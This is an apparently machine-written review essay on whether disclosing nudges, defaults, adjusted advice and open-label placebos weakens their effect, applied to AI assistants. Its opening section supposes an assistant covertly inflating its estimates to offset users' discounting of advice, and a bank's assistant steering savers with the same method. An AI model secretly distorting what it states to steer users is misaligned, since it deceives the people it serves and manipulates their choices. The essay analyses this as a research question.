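# Does disclosing a corrective intervention destroy its effect? Evidence for AI assistants

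## Corrective interventions and what it means to disclose one

A corrective intervention is an influence chosen to offset a known bias in another person's judgment or choice, for that person's benefit. For example, a cafeteria manager might put the fruit ahead of the cake because she knows that diners tend to take what they reach first and that many of them want to lose weight. Disclosing the intervention means telling the diners about it. Philosophers and behavioural scientists have argued since at least 2008 over whether such influences keep working once people know about them. The question now applies to AI assistants too, which could correct for their users' biases in many small ways, with or without telling them.

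Advice gives a simple case. Suppose a user guesses that a kitchen renovation will take 10 weeks, then asks an AI assistant, which estimates 20. Psychologists have studied for decades how far people revise an estimate after seeing an adviser's. The "weight of advice" is the distance the person moves divided by the distance to the advice, so 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it fully. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisers who sounded poor, 37% towards those described neutrally and 48% towards those who sounded good. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) gives the overall average from that pool as 0.39. At that rate the user would end up at about 14 weeks. If the two estimates were independent and equally good, the user should give the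 advice a weight of 0.5, and more if the assistant's estimate were better. The assistant could correct for this by stating 36 weeks instead of 20, so that a user who moved 39% of the way would end up at about 20.

People also follow AI advice only partway. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed each of them either an aggressive or a cautious AI-generated portfolio. The two groups' final choices differed by about 37% as much as the portfolios did. Neither portfolio was the right answer, so this partial movement was not necessarily too small. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a clearer case of error, in which Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and on average read no better with the AI's help than without it.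 But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points to earlier experiments in which people trusted computers too much. An assistant that inflated every estimate would push some users past the truth, so it needs reason to think that a particular user discounts good advice on the kind of question being asked.

Whether an influence is corrective depends on whose interest it serves, not on the technique. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) model an adviser who overstates a recommendation to offset the pull of the user's first opinion, while the user takes the number at face value. The adviser's target can be the truth or an objective of the adviser's institution, and the algebra is the same for both. A bank's assistant could therefore steer savers into the bank's own funds with the same formula that a disinterested assistant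 would use to offset their timidity.

The philosopher Luc Bovens makes this distinction in more detail in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008). A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts choices without forbidding any or changing incentives much. Some nudges bring a choice into line with what the person wants overall by making up for ignorance, inertia, weakness of will or queasiness (many people have no objection to donating their organs but would rather not think about it). Other nudges get people to do things that are good for society but leave them somewhat worse off, and those are not corrections. Much of the experimental evidence on disclosure comes from nudges that are not corrective. Michaelsen points out in *Transparency and nudging* (2024) that the most common task in that research asks participants to answer extra survey questions without pay, which is a favour to the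 researcher.

Plain information is harder to distinguish from a corrective intervention. An assistant that states 20 weeks and gives its reasons is informing the user, and any change of mind comes from the reasons. Bovens treats public health campaigns the same way, as long as they supply facts or make existing reasons more vivid. But campaigners who report the share of people who have registered as organ donors, rather than the share who have not, have chosen that fact for its effect, and Bovens concedes that such a campaign "has a bit of Nudge in it". An argument can also be a corrective intervention if the assistant selects or orders its points with the listener's bias in mind.

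### What a disclosure contains and when it comes

In the renovation case the assistant could tell the user any or all of the following:

- that it adjusted the figure (existence);
- that it did so to bring the user nearer the truth (purpose);
- that people usually move only part of the way towards advice, and the adjustment makes up for this (mechanism);
- that it added 16 weeks (size);
- that the company behind the assistant chose this policy, or that the user switched it on (source).

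Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, name all of these except size. The omission makes sense because most nudge experiments use a default, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing, and a pre-ticked box has no hidden size to disclose. When an intervention involves a number, the user would most like to know the size.

Writers disagree about how much a disclosure has to contain. *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* counts a nudge as transparent if the people it affects can work out who designed it, with what intention and by what means. Michaelsen proposes a less demanding standard for guarding against manipulation. Under this standard, people should know that there is an attempt to influence them, and in which direction. Some well-known experiments on "transparent" nudges don't meet even this standard. In *Why Policymakers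 Should Be Transparent About the Behavioural Interventions They Use*, Bruns and Paunov (2021) systematically classify the possible components of a disclosure, and later authors count eight or nine components in their scheme. Participants in two experiments that both report "the effect of disclosure" may therefore have been told quite different things.

Disclosures also vary in timing. A disclosure can come before the choice, when the person can still prepare to resist the influence, or alongside it. It can come afterwards, with a chance to revise, in which case a study should measure whether the influence persists when the person reconsiders. A disclosure can also be a standing policy, as when a government publicly states that it uses nudges in general. A user who had read such a policy from an AI developer would know that the assistant sometimes adjusts its estimates, but not whether it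 had adjusted a particular one.

People sometimes miss a disclosure they are shown or notice an intervention that nobody disclosed. Michaelsen cites several experiments in which only about half of the participants, or fewer, could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure they had just seen. In one student sample, 71% noticed a default that nobody had pointed out. When both happen in the same study, the "disclosed" and "undisclosed" groups differ much less in what they know than a reader would expect from their labels, so a finding that disclosure made no difference is not very surprising.

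### Bovens's conjecture

Besides the cafeteria, Bovens's essay discusses Save More Tomorrow, which asks employees well in advance to commit part of next year's raise to their pension, because people find it easier to give up money they do not yet have. Bovens writes that such techniques "do work best in the dark" and that each instance becomes less effective the more openly the designer announces it, a claim that later experiments set out to test.

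The reasoning is that people who see what is influencing their choice tend to correct themselves, because they cannot endorse that influence. For example, a snack is not worth eating just because it comes first in the line. Bovens borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's example of new-car buyers who add an expensive radio on the day of purchase but would never spend that much on the same radio a day later. When somebody points this out, they try to be consistent, but Bovens concedes that they could do so either by refusing the radio now or by buying it tomorrow.

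That concession seems to deserve more weight than Bovens gives it. A diner who wants to lose weight and reads a sign explaining why the fruit comes first has no obvious reason to correct for the placement by choosing the cake. When an intervention serves a person's own aims, self-correction may lead to the same choice as the intervention. Bovens offers no experiments, and says only that the cafeteria rearrangement "may be less successful" with disclosure.

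Policymakers shared the worry. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, recount that a 2011 House of Lords report preferred direct disclosure on ethical grounds but accepted nudges that a perceptive person could spot, partly because fuller transparency "might limit the effectiveness of the intervention". If the conjecture is true, honesty and helpfulness conflict, because an assistant could rid its users of their biases only by not telling them about the corrections. The severity of the conflict depends on how much of the effect disclosure removes, and it would be minor if the loss were only a tenth.

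### The share retained

The natural measure compares people who get no intervention, people who get one without being told, and people who get one with a disclosure.

share retained = (disclosed − none) / (undisclosed − none)

Suppose that 20% of diners take fruit in the ordinary layout, 40% when the manager quietly moves it to the front, and 35% when a sign explains the move. The share of the effect retained is (35 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 75%. A value of 100% means that disclosure did not weaken the effect, and a value of 0 means that disclosure destroyed it. Above 100%, disclosure strengthened the effect, and below 0, the disclosed intervention backfired.

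Without the ordinary layout, the experiment would produce only the 40% and 35% figures. The sign could have removed most of the effect even though these figures are close. If 34% of diners would have taken fruit anyway, the sign removed five of the six points gained by the rearrangement, and only 17% of the effect remained. Distinguishing this case from the previous one requires a group that gets no intervention.

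The same formula distinguishes the claim that a disclosed intervention still works, which means that the share is above zero, from the much stronger claim that it works as well as an undisclosed one, which means that the share is close to 100%. A small experiment that detects no difference between the disclosed and undisclosed groups does not establish the stronger claim. A null result is also uninformative if the intervention had no effect in the first place. Michaelsen mentions a vaccination study in which disclosure did not change the effect of the nudges, but the nudges had not raised intentions to begin with.

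*Warning* reports an experiment that had no baseline but could still show whether disclosure weakened the effect of defaults. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person would want near death. Answers on the form were already ticked, favouring either comfort or prolonging life. Among people who learned of the defaults only afterwards, 46.9% of answers about specific treatments favoured comfort under the comfort default and 30.2% did under the life-prolonging default, a gap of about 17 points. Among people who learned of them beforehand, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of about 10 points. The defaults still had an effect when disclosed beforehand, but a smaller one.

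Dividing the second gap by the first gives 57%, which is a fair average for the two defaults together because the missing baseline cancels out of the subtraction. The figure for each default alone still depends on that baseline. If 45% of answers would have favoured comfort on a blank form, the default to prolong life kept about a quarter of its effect after disclosure. If 40% would have, that default kept none of its effect and slightly backfired. Nobody made the first set of choices on a blank form, so the experiment cannot show which baseline is right.

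Random chance is a poor substitute for a control group that gets no nudge. In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) asked people to pick one of five categories of online study, with the 11-to-13-minute category preselected, and compared the results with the 20% expected from random choice. But every category paid the same, so even without a nudge people had good reason to pick a shorter one. Bruns and colleagues gathered 23 publications that compare disclosed with undisclosed nudges and found that few included a group without any nudge. Disclosure appeared to strengthen the nudges slightly across the whole collection, but this advantage disappeared in the subset that had such a group.

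People may also respond to the disclosure itself. Michaelsen calls an intervention combined with its disclosure a "double nudge" and cites an experiment in which the disclosure statement alone moved people more than the default did. A share can therefore exceed 100% without the original intervention becoming more effective. A fourth group that sees the disclosure but not the intervention would show how much the disclosure contributes.

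### How disclosure could weaken a correction, or strengthen it

A user who learns the size of an adjustment can decode it by working back to what the adviser really believes. If the user learns that the assistant added 16 weeks, they subtract the 16, move their estimate the usual distance towards 20, and end up back at 14. An inert pill may fail for a different reason. It helps only because the patient expects it to, and the patient may stop expecting that after learning that the pill has no active ingredient.

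Writers on nudging most often cite reactance as the reason disclosure might destroy an intervention's effect. Reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, is resistance to an influence that feels like a threat to one's freedom to choose. According to *When Visual Communication Backfires*, people who believe a choice is free feel an urge to restore that freedom when something threatens it, and an attempt at persuasion is enough of a threat. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* describes reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts, which a meta-analysis of 20 studies supports. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire. For example, *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* asked viewers whether the message had tried to make a decision for them and whether it left them irritated or angry.

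Disclosure does not always raise reactance. In an experiment on smart thermostats, *Don't touch that dial* reports more anger and more negative thoughts when the device changed the temperature without explanation than when it gave a reason. People noticed the change in both cases. Secrecy also carries a risk. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists concern about deception as a motive for resisting that is separate from any threat to freedom, and a user who discovers a hidden correction has both motives.

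Disclosure can also make a correction stronger. People may read it as a recommendation, because somebody thought the option good enough to steer them towards it. Loewenstein and colleagues prevented that reading by telling participants that others had received the opposite default, which may partly explain why their effect shrank. Disclosure may also raise trust in whoever makes it. In the second of two experiments by Paunov and colleagues, 44% of participants kept the preselected option when nobody explained its purpose, 53% when a note said the law required the explanation, and 71% when the note said the explanation was voluntary. Earlier work by the same group attributed part of such gains to people finding the default-setter more sincere. An assistant that discloses its corrections only because a regulator requires it may therefore get less of this benefit than one that does so voluntarily.

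## Defaults and other nudges after people are told about them

Most experiments on disclosure use defaults. When an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, far more of them save than when they have to sign up, although the options are the same. Bruns and colleagues list seven proposed explanations for the effect of defaults. Three matter most for disclosure: opting out takes effort, people compare other options with the preselected one, and they read the preselection as advice. Disclosing a default should affect each of these differently.

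### How defaults work

Effort is the simplest explanation. To leave a default, a person has to notice it, form an opinion and then do something, if only untick a box. Even small amounts of effort matter a lot. In *Designing Consent*, a field experiment that randomised cookie banners, extra clicks pushed users strongly towards options that were easier to reach, and many users dismissed the banner without choosing anything. Telling users that the designer had put an option behind two extra clicks would not remove the clicks, so a default that works through effort should mostly survive disclosure. However, Patrik Michaelsen and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose 2023 book Bruns and colleagues summarise, argue that a message about the default may get people to think about the choice. Someone who is already thinking about it has less reason to leave the box alone.

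People also tend to treat the preselected option as something they already have. A patient whose form has "comfort care" ticked asks what they would give up by switching, and so thinks first of the reasons to keep it. Disclosure should make little difference to this effect, because a patient who knows the option was preselected still doesn't know what they would have chosen on a blank form, so they can't easily correct for it.

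When people take a default as advice, the content of the disclosure matters most. If a pension provider explains that it preselected a 10% contribution because most savers regret saving less, the advice becomes explicit and probably stronger. If the provider admits that it earns a fee on every contribution, the advice becomes less credible. If it reveals that a computer picked the figure at random, savers no longer have a reason to treat the figure as advice.

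### Living wills with the answers already ticked

For their experiment on hypothetical advance directives, Loewenstein and colleagues emailed 4,872 Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers. The volunteers were unpaid and about 50 years old on average. The form asked them to choose an overall goal (live as long as possible, relieve pain and suffering, or leave the matter to others) and then to make decisions about resuscitation, dialysis, a feeding tube, intensive care and a ventilator. They could accept each treatment, decline it in favour of comfort, or let a relative or someone else decide.

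The researchers randomly assigned people to a form with options already ticked in favour of either comfort or prolonging life, and to either a warning beforehand or an explanation afterwards. Everyone then filled in the form again with nothing ticked.

Participants who got the warning read that defaults are "decisions that go into effect if people don't take actions to do something different". They also read that two groups had opposite answers ticked, and that they should tick and initial another box if they wanted something else. The warning disclosed the defaults but did not mention that people tend to keep ticked answers.

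The table shows how often answers about specific treatments favoured comfort on the first and second forms. The last column compares each gap with the 16.7-point gap among people who had no warning.

| | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Gap (points) | Relative to the unwarned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 | 100% |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 | 57% |
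| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 | 66% |
| Second form, warned from the start | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 | 50% |

The 57% is rough. It becomes 63% when calculated from the answers that chose to prolong life instead of those that chose comfort. Among the warned participants, the default had a statistically significant effect for dialysis and for the average of the five treatments, but not for any of the other four treatments separately.

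The sample size is also unclear. The article gives both 758 and 1,027 as the number of participants, but the percentages it reports for overall goals fit groups of 125, 104, 133 and 124 people, or 486 in total. With groups that small, a drop from 17 points to 10 could be due to chance. The result is compatible with anything from no loss to the loss of most of the effect.

Even if the drop is real, resistance may not be the cause, because the warning also removed any implied recommendation. The warned participants knew that others had received the opposite ticks, so they had no reason to think their own reflected anyone's view of the best choice. The unwarned participants could still take theirs as advice when they filled in the first form. Some of the missing seven points may therefore come from the loss of that advice. A hospital would not lose it by telling patients that it had preselected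 comfort care because most patients want it. Loewenstein and colleagues conjecture that a disclosure of that kind would have preserved more of the effect.

The warning also weakened the life-prolonging default more than the comfort default. Under the comfort default, comfort answers rose by 4 points and life-prolonging answers by 3. Under the life-prolonging default, comfort answers rose by 11 points and life-prolonging answers fell by 4. More than three quarters of participants in every group had named comfort as their overall goal, so the warning mainly undid the default that went against what most of them wanted. This is encouraging for corrective interventions, which by definition serve the person's own aims. But the article reports no test of this difference. Warned participants also left fewer decisions to other people (about 22% of answers, down from 28%), which suggests that the warning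 made them engage with the form, and thinking harder about it may itself have made them favour comfort.

People filled in the second form after learning of the default. Nothing was ticked in advance this time and everyone had to answer again, so effort can't explain why the two groups still differed by 11 points. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the first form changed how people thought about the treatments, that people didn't bother to reconsider, or that they wanted to be consistent. In some other settings, though, people who learned of a default and then chose again were no more likely to take the preselected option than people who never saw a default.

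The ticks did not affect participants' overall goals, with or without a warning. Loewenstein and colleagues note that defaults did change the overall goals of seriously ill patients completing real directives, and suggest that their highly educated volunteers may have had firmer views. So this experiment does not show whether the strongest default effects in this area persist after disclosure.

### When disclosure changes nothing

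In seven consumer experiments reported in *Ethically deployed defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016), disclosing a default changed how fair people thought it was but did not make it less influential. The tasks included sharing personal data, choosing food and picking amenities for an imaginary apartment. The food experiment took place in the field, and Michaelsen found no other field test of a disclosed default with real consequences.

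Steffel and colleagues attribute the result to consumers not knowing how to counter the bias. A default makes people focus on reasons to choose it, and a warning does not give them reasons to choose something else. This fits the prediction for defaults that work as a point of comparison. Bovens assumed that people will correct for an influence they can see, but they also need to know how to correct for it.

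In *Default choices have big impact*, published in The Conversation, the researchers add that disclosed defaults kept working even when the people who set them had selfish motives. They consider this good news for organisations that worry about disclosing their defaults, but bad news for anyone who hoped disclosure would protect consumers. A disclosed default can therefore keep working on people who would not endorse it, so its continued effect is poor evidence that they agree with it.

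Disclosure seems to affect what people think of whoever set the default, depending on when they are told. Some of the experiments Michaelsen reviews found that people who learned of a default in advance thought no worse of the person who set it, but in two others, people who found out afterwards did think worse of that person. Feelings of being pressured or manipulated rose slightly or not at all with disclosure.

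### When disclosure raises compliance

Yavor Paunov, Wänke and Vogel published two papers in 2019 in which disclosure made defaults more effective. Paunov builds on them in the dissertation *Transparent defaulting*, arguing that combining a default with a disclosure produces more compliance than either does alone. According to Michaelsen, most of this group's studies compare several disclosure messages, and each found at least one that increased compliance. In the 2019 papers, the group also found signs that disclosure could make people feel more deceived, but a later experiment did not confirm this.

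The reason for the gains may be specific to these experiments. The task is usually a favour to the researchers, so disclosing the default's purpose tells participants what the researchers want. Michaelsen quotes one statement from this literature in which participants are told that by complying "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". People on online panels depend on researchers to approve their work and sometimes to pay them, so they have good reason to comply. An AI assistant that disclosed a default in a user's pension form would not have this power over the user.

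*The Influence of Transparency on Default Effects*, a master's thesis, tried to replicate the positive effect but did not find it. It compared a disclosed default, an undisclosed default and a control condition. Participants considered both defaults less fair than the control and felt some pressure from them. One thesis is not strong evidence, but it suggests that the positive effect depends on the task or the wording.

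### When disclosure weakens the default

In a donation experiment by Gråd and colleagues, described by Michaelsen, participants could give part of a 50-cent bonus to charity. Disclosing the default reduced the proportion who gave something from 62% to 50%. This was the only experiment with defaults and real stakes in Michaelsen's review in which disclosure reduced the effect. Steffel's work on apartments was a partial case, since disclosure reduced choices of luxury amenities but not of environmentally friendly ones.

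Reactance can explain such losses, but it does not always harm the person who feels it. In a conference poster, Chew (2023) examined how people react when they learn that a default for medical care conflicts with their preferences. They felt more reactance than people given no default, and their odds of wanting to learn how to record their own wishes were about 1.8 times as high. The disclosure had no clear remaining effect once the analysis accounted for reactance. In this case, reactance prompted people to protect their own interests. They would have had much less to resist if the default had matched their preferences.

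A 2025 experiment by Tobias Schütze and colleagues looked for reactance among donors. Lau reports in *When Nudges Speak Up* that 623 participants decided how much of €10 to give away, with a one-in-ten chance that the decision would count. Some saw €10 preselected, with or without a notice that the amount was "pre-selected so as to achieve maximum donations". Others saw €0 preselected or no default. The notice did not weaken the default on average. Among people who took longer to decide, the notice was associated with higher donations (€5.73 against €4.20). However, slow deciders who were also highly reactant more often rejected the default and gave nothing, especially when the notice was in bold.

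There are two reasons to be cautious about these subgroup results. Reading a notice takes time and may turn a fast decider into a slow one, so the slow deciders in the two groups may not be the same kind of people. The average donation was also between €4 and €5 in every condition, including those with €0 preselected and with no default, so the default may have had little effect for the notice to weaken.

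### What the pooled experiments show

Bruns and colleagues gathered 23 publications containing 117 results from 15,855 participants. Of these results, 55 concerned what people chose, and the rest concerned perceptions, reactions and intentions. Disclosed nudges affected choices more than undisclosed ones, by an average of 0.12 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Disclosure had no clear effect on the other outcomes.

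An invented example can turn this g into a share retained. Suppose that 30% of people would choose an option without a nudge and that 50% choose it under an undisclosed nudge. With a standard conversion between g and percentages, the estimates from the meta-analysis would look like this:

| Estimate | g (95% interval) | Choosing the option after disclosure | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results on choices | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.23) | 55% | 127% |
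| Preregistered results only | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.13) | 52% | 109% |
| Correction using the standard error | −0.09 (−0.27 to 0.08) | 46% | 80% |
| Correction using its square | −0.04 (−0.13 to 0.06) | 48% | 91% |
| Selection model | 0.40 (0.16 to 0.63) | 67% | 187% |

The corrections were applied because small studies in the collection favoured disclosure more than large ones did, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. The two corrections based on the standard error extrapolate from the small studies through the large ones to a hypothetical study with no sampling error, and both give estimates slightly below zero. The selection model instead estimates how publication depends on statistical significance. It raises the estimate to 0.40, which would make sense if significant results in favour of disclosure were missing from the literature. That is possible,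 since researchers in this field welcome the finding that disclosure makes no difference, but Bruns and colleagues also point to the influence of a few studies with very large effects. Because corrections for the same problem disagree this much, the average of 0.12 should carry little weight.

The averages by subject are more informative. They were 0.01 for environmental choices, 0.02 for helping others, 0.05 for health and 0.23 for a category called "other", which supplied 24 of the 55 results on choices. Bruns and colleagues note that several studies in this last category used disclosures that explicitly ask participants to help the researchers. Without that category, there is little sign that disclosure strengthens or weakens nudges. The interval for environmental choices, from −0.06 to 0.07, is narrow enough to be useful. In the invented example, its lower end would mean losing about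 3 of the 20 points, so the share retained would be 86%.

In the studies with a no-nudge group, where disclosure showed no advantage, Bruns and colleagues separately averaged 50 comparisons of undisclosed nudges with no nudge and 52 comparisons of disclosed nudges with no nudge. These averages are the meta-analysis's closest measure of how much of a nudge's effect remains after disclosure. But comparing the two averages is an imprecise test, because much of the variation comes from differences between studies that are unrelated to disclosure.

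The collection is also narrow. About 88% of the results concern defaults, and 102 of the 117 come from online studies. Only 20 of the tests were preregistered. The 23 publications do not include Loewenstein's advance-directive experiment, in which the apparent loss was large.

### Nudges other than defaults

Michaelsen describes two field experiments similar to Bovens's cafeteria example, one at train-station shops and one with takeaway food. Researchers moved healthier products to more prominent places, and disclosure had no detectable effect in either experiment. The takeaway study, by Cheung and colleagues, supplied the only two results that Bruns and colleagues class as field evidence, with 589 and 1,090 observations and a combined g of 0.02.

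The interval around that estimate runs from −0.08 to 0.12, so it does not rule out a small loss. Near the middle of the scale, a g of −0.08 is a loss of between 3 and 4 percentage points. That would only slightly weaken a default that moves people by 20 points, but it would remove most of the effect of a rearranged shelf that moves them by 5. Weaker nudges therefore need larger experiments to show that they survive disclosure. Michaelsen adds that the field studies used brief disclosures and uncontroversial choices.

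In online experiments on other techniques, disclosure did not change the effect of sorting products by carbon footprint or of a moral appeal to give to charity. It also made no difference to a social norm message, which tells people what others do, when the message was about charitable giving. But it weakened one that encouraged participants to pick a high-risk, high-payoff lottery. Here again, the nudge that disclosure weakened promoted something many people may not have wanted.

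*Unpacking transparency in nudging*, published in 2026, comes closer to the design needed to answer the question. Its 1,916 participants each picked one of nine dishes from a cafeteria menu, with a chance to win a voucher for it. One group saw a plain menu. The other five saw vegetarian dishes in a separate frame labelled "chef's choice", with sustainability scores. Four of these five groups also saw a notice. The shortest notice read "We use behavioural insights to steer your choice". The other three added the purpose (more sustainable dishes), the mechanism (the label, frame and scores), or both.

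The supplement to the article gives regression results for a restricted sample of 1,059 people, which convert to the percentages below.

| Menu | Chose a sustainable dish | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 33% | |
| Nudge without a notice | 45% | 100% |
| Notice that a nudge exists | 40% | 56% |
| Notice with purpose | 47% | 117% |
| Notice with mechanism | 49% | 140% |
| Notice with both | 52% | 164% |

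None of the four notices differed significantly from the undisclosed nudge. The barest notice did worst and the fullest did best, but that order could be due to chance. It is plausible, though, because people who read only that someone is steering them may suspect a motive that an explanation would rule out.

The sample probably also exaggerates the effect of every nudged menu. It includes all 355 people who saw the plain menu but only 704 of the 1,561 who saw the nudge, presumably those who had noticed the label and could recall the notice. People who ordered the chef's choice were probably more likely to remember the label, and so to be included.

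In the full sample, the differences were smaller. The 90% interval for the bare notice ran from a 12-point reduction in sustainable choices to a 1-point increase. For the notice with both purpose and mechanism, it ran from a reduction of about 4 points to an increase of about 10. Only the notice with the mechanism alone passed a statistical test for equivalence to no notice, defined as a difference within 7.6 points. People who saw the nudged menu scored slightly higher on reactance than people who saw the plain one, but the notices did not increase reactance further.

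Another recent experiment, *Being transparent about personalization* (2025), tested nudges that appear at the moment of choice. When participants added an unhealthy product to their basket in a mock supermarket app, a message, sometimes tailored to the person, encouraged a healthier choice. Disclosing the nudges did not change purchases, reactance or participants' sense of autonomy. These messages are closer to what an AI assistant might do in conversation than a pre-ticked box is. However, with 200 participants across four conditions, the experiment could have detected only a large loss of effect.

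### Has anyone falsified Bovens's conjecture?

Michaelsen and Sunstein concluded in their 2023 book on defaults that disclosure does not reduce the effect of a default, and that to this extent Bovens's conjecture "has been falsified". Bruns and colleagues quote this and call it a relatively strong claim. They agree that the evidence does not support the conjecture, but want more tests with other nudges and in the field before anyone generalises.

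The evidence refutes one reading of Bovens, that nudges work only when people are unaware of them, because disclosed defaults still have an effect. Bovens also wrote that a nudge works less well the more openly the designer announces it. Even a small loss of effect would make that claim true, and most of these experiments could not have detected a small or moderate loss.

They also test the effect of receiving a notice, which is different from the effect of knowing about the nudge. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, cited by Michaelsen, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option without a disclosure, and almost 60% noticed it with one. Suppose the default had no effect on people who noticed it and worked fully on everyone else. It would then work on about two thirds of people without a disclosure and about 40% with one. The disclosed default would retain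 about 60% of the original effect, even though it had no effect on anyone who noticed it.

The same arithmetic applies to the more reassuring results. If people noticed defaults at those rates in an experiment where the disclosed default kept 86% of its effect, noticing would have removed nearly half of the effect on those who noticed. An AI assistant that explains a correction in conversation may well reach a higher proportion of users than a line of text on a survey page. If awareness does weaken nudges, the correction could then lose more of its effect than these experiments suggest. Michaelsen (2024) is more cautious than the book, reporting that telling people about a nudge almost never reduces its effect but that few studies confirm participants were aware of it. The few that checked suggest that aware people choose much as others do.

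What a nudge promotes may matter more than whether people know about it. Disclosure weakened defaults or norms that led people to give away money, buy luxury amenities, take a risky lottery or prolong their lives with less comfort. In each case, many participants probably had their own reasons to choose otherwise. But these examples are few and easy to pick out after the fact, and other defaults that led people to give money away still worked after disclosure. Michaelsen also thinks that the fit between a nudge and a person's values probably matters and that researchers have hardly studied it. Researchers could ask people what they want, present them with a disclosed default weeks later, and compare those whose wishes it serves with those whose wishes it opposes. Only the first group's result would be relevant to corrective interventions.

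## Placebos given without deception

A placebo is an inert treatment, such as a cellulose capsule, that a patient takes in the hope of feeling better. It seems to be the hardest kind of influence to disclose without destroying its effect, because it appears to work only if the patient falsely believes it contains medicine.

Many doctors behave as if disclosing a placebo would destroy its effect. *Bridging placebo studies with physiotherapy* (Druart, 2023) cites a Swiss survey in which, in 89% of cases, practitioners who gave pure placebos either called them "a drug or a therapy" or said nothing about them. An open-label placebo tests this assumption, because the doctor tells the patient that the treatment is inert before the patient takes it.

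Placebos are relevant here because they seem to work at least partly by raising expectations. An AI assistant does something similar when it tells a nervous user that an exam will probably go well. Placebos are not usually corrective interventions in the strict sense, since a person in pain has not necessarily misjudged anything.

### What patients hear

In 1965 Park and Covi gave sugar pills to psychiatric outpatients and told them what the pills were. The patients improved, but the study had no comparison group, as Spille, Fendel and colleagues (2023), in *Open-label placebos*, note. Research took off only after Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010), in *Placebos without Deception*, ran a randomised trial with a script that most later trials have borrowed from. A doctor or nurse explained that the pills were inactive, like sugar pills, and spent about 15 minutes on four points:

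- the placebo effect is powerful;
- the body can respond to pills automatically, as Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell;
- a positive attitude helps but is not necessary;
- taking the pills faithfully is critical.

von Wernsdorff, Loef and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of open-label placebos in clinical trials*, list what patients heard in other trials. Psychiatrists in a depression trial said that placebos are roughly 80% as effective as antidepressants. Researchers in a back pain trial showed patients a television report with interviews from an earlier placebo trial. In a trial on menopausal hot flushes, the researchers admitted that they did not know whether open placebos would help and encouraged patients to "give it a try".

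These disclosures contain much more than the one-line notices in most nudge experiments. Patients are told that they are getting a placebo, what it is for, how it is supposed to work and why they should try it. They can no longer expect relief from a drug, but they have a new reason to expect it, which is that pills like this have helped other people.

The second reason can be disputed. Kaptchuk and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 202 trials in 60 medical conditions that found little evidence of clinically meaningful placebo effects in general, although the effects were larger in 28 trials designed to study placebos. A doctor who says that the placebo effect is powerful without mentioning this evidence may be overstating the pill's benefits, even after disclosing what it contains.

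### The irritable bowel trial

Irritable bowel syndrome causes abdominal pain and disturbed bowel habits, and doctors judge its severity mainly by asking the patient. Kaptchuk and colleagues recruited 80 patients through advertisements for a "novel mind-body management study". After everyone heard the script, the researchers randomly assigned 37 patients to take pills from a bottle labelled "placebo pills" twice a day for three weeks, and 43 to receive no treatment. Both groups spent similar amounts of time with the same friendly doctor or nurse.

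At the end of the trial, 59% of the placebo group and 35% of the untreated group reported adequate relief over the past week. On a seven-point scale of overall change, where 4 means no change and 5 means slightly improved, the placebo group averaged 5.0 and the untreated group 3.9. Symptom severity, scored out of 500, fell by 92 points with the placebo and by 46 without it. Kaptchuk and colleagues treat a drop of 50 points as a meaningful improvement for a patient, so the untreated group came close to one. Quality of life also improved more in the placebo group, but that difference could have been due to chance.

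Most patients seem to have understood what they were taking. Of the 29 who answered a question about what was in the pills, 22 wrote "nothing" or named something like sugar or flour. Only one suspected a test medication.

The trial was small and short, and randomisation left the groups somewhat unequal. At the start, 54% of the placebo group were taking medication for their condition, compared with 35% of the others. All the patients had agreed to keep their doses constant, but those on medication may differ in other ways. Kaptchuk and colleagues call the trial a "proof-of-principle" study and ask for a larger one.

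### Why the estimates fell

Reviews of this research measure effects as standardised differences, the gap between two groups' average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. *Effects of placebos without deception compared with no treatment* (Charlesworth and colleagues, 2017) pooled five trials and found an effect of 0.88. Von Wernsdorff and colleagues (2021) found 0.72 in 11 trials. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) found 0.35 in 60 trials with 4,648 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person on an open placebo does better than 81% of the comparison group when the effect is 0.88, and better than 64% when it is 0.35.

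The first two reviews included only patients, but 37 of the 60 trials in the newest one used generally healthy volunteers, who have less room to improve. The table breaks down the newest estimate.

| Comparisons in the 2025 review | Number | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63 | 0.35 (0.26 to 0.44) |
| Patients | 24 | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.57) |
| Healthy volunteers | 39 | 0.29 (0.17 to 0.42) |
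| Self-reported outcomes | 55 | 0.39 (0.30 to 0.49) |
| Objective outcomes | 17 | 0.09 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
| Script with persuasive points | 55 | 0.38 (0.30 to 0.47) |
| Script without them | 8 | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.46) |

The effect was 0.47 for patients alone. Including healthy people therefore accounts for about a third of the drop since 2021 (0.12 of 0.37) and less than a quarter of the drop since 2017, and the rest of the decline occurred among patients.

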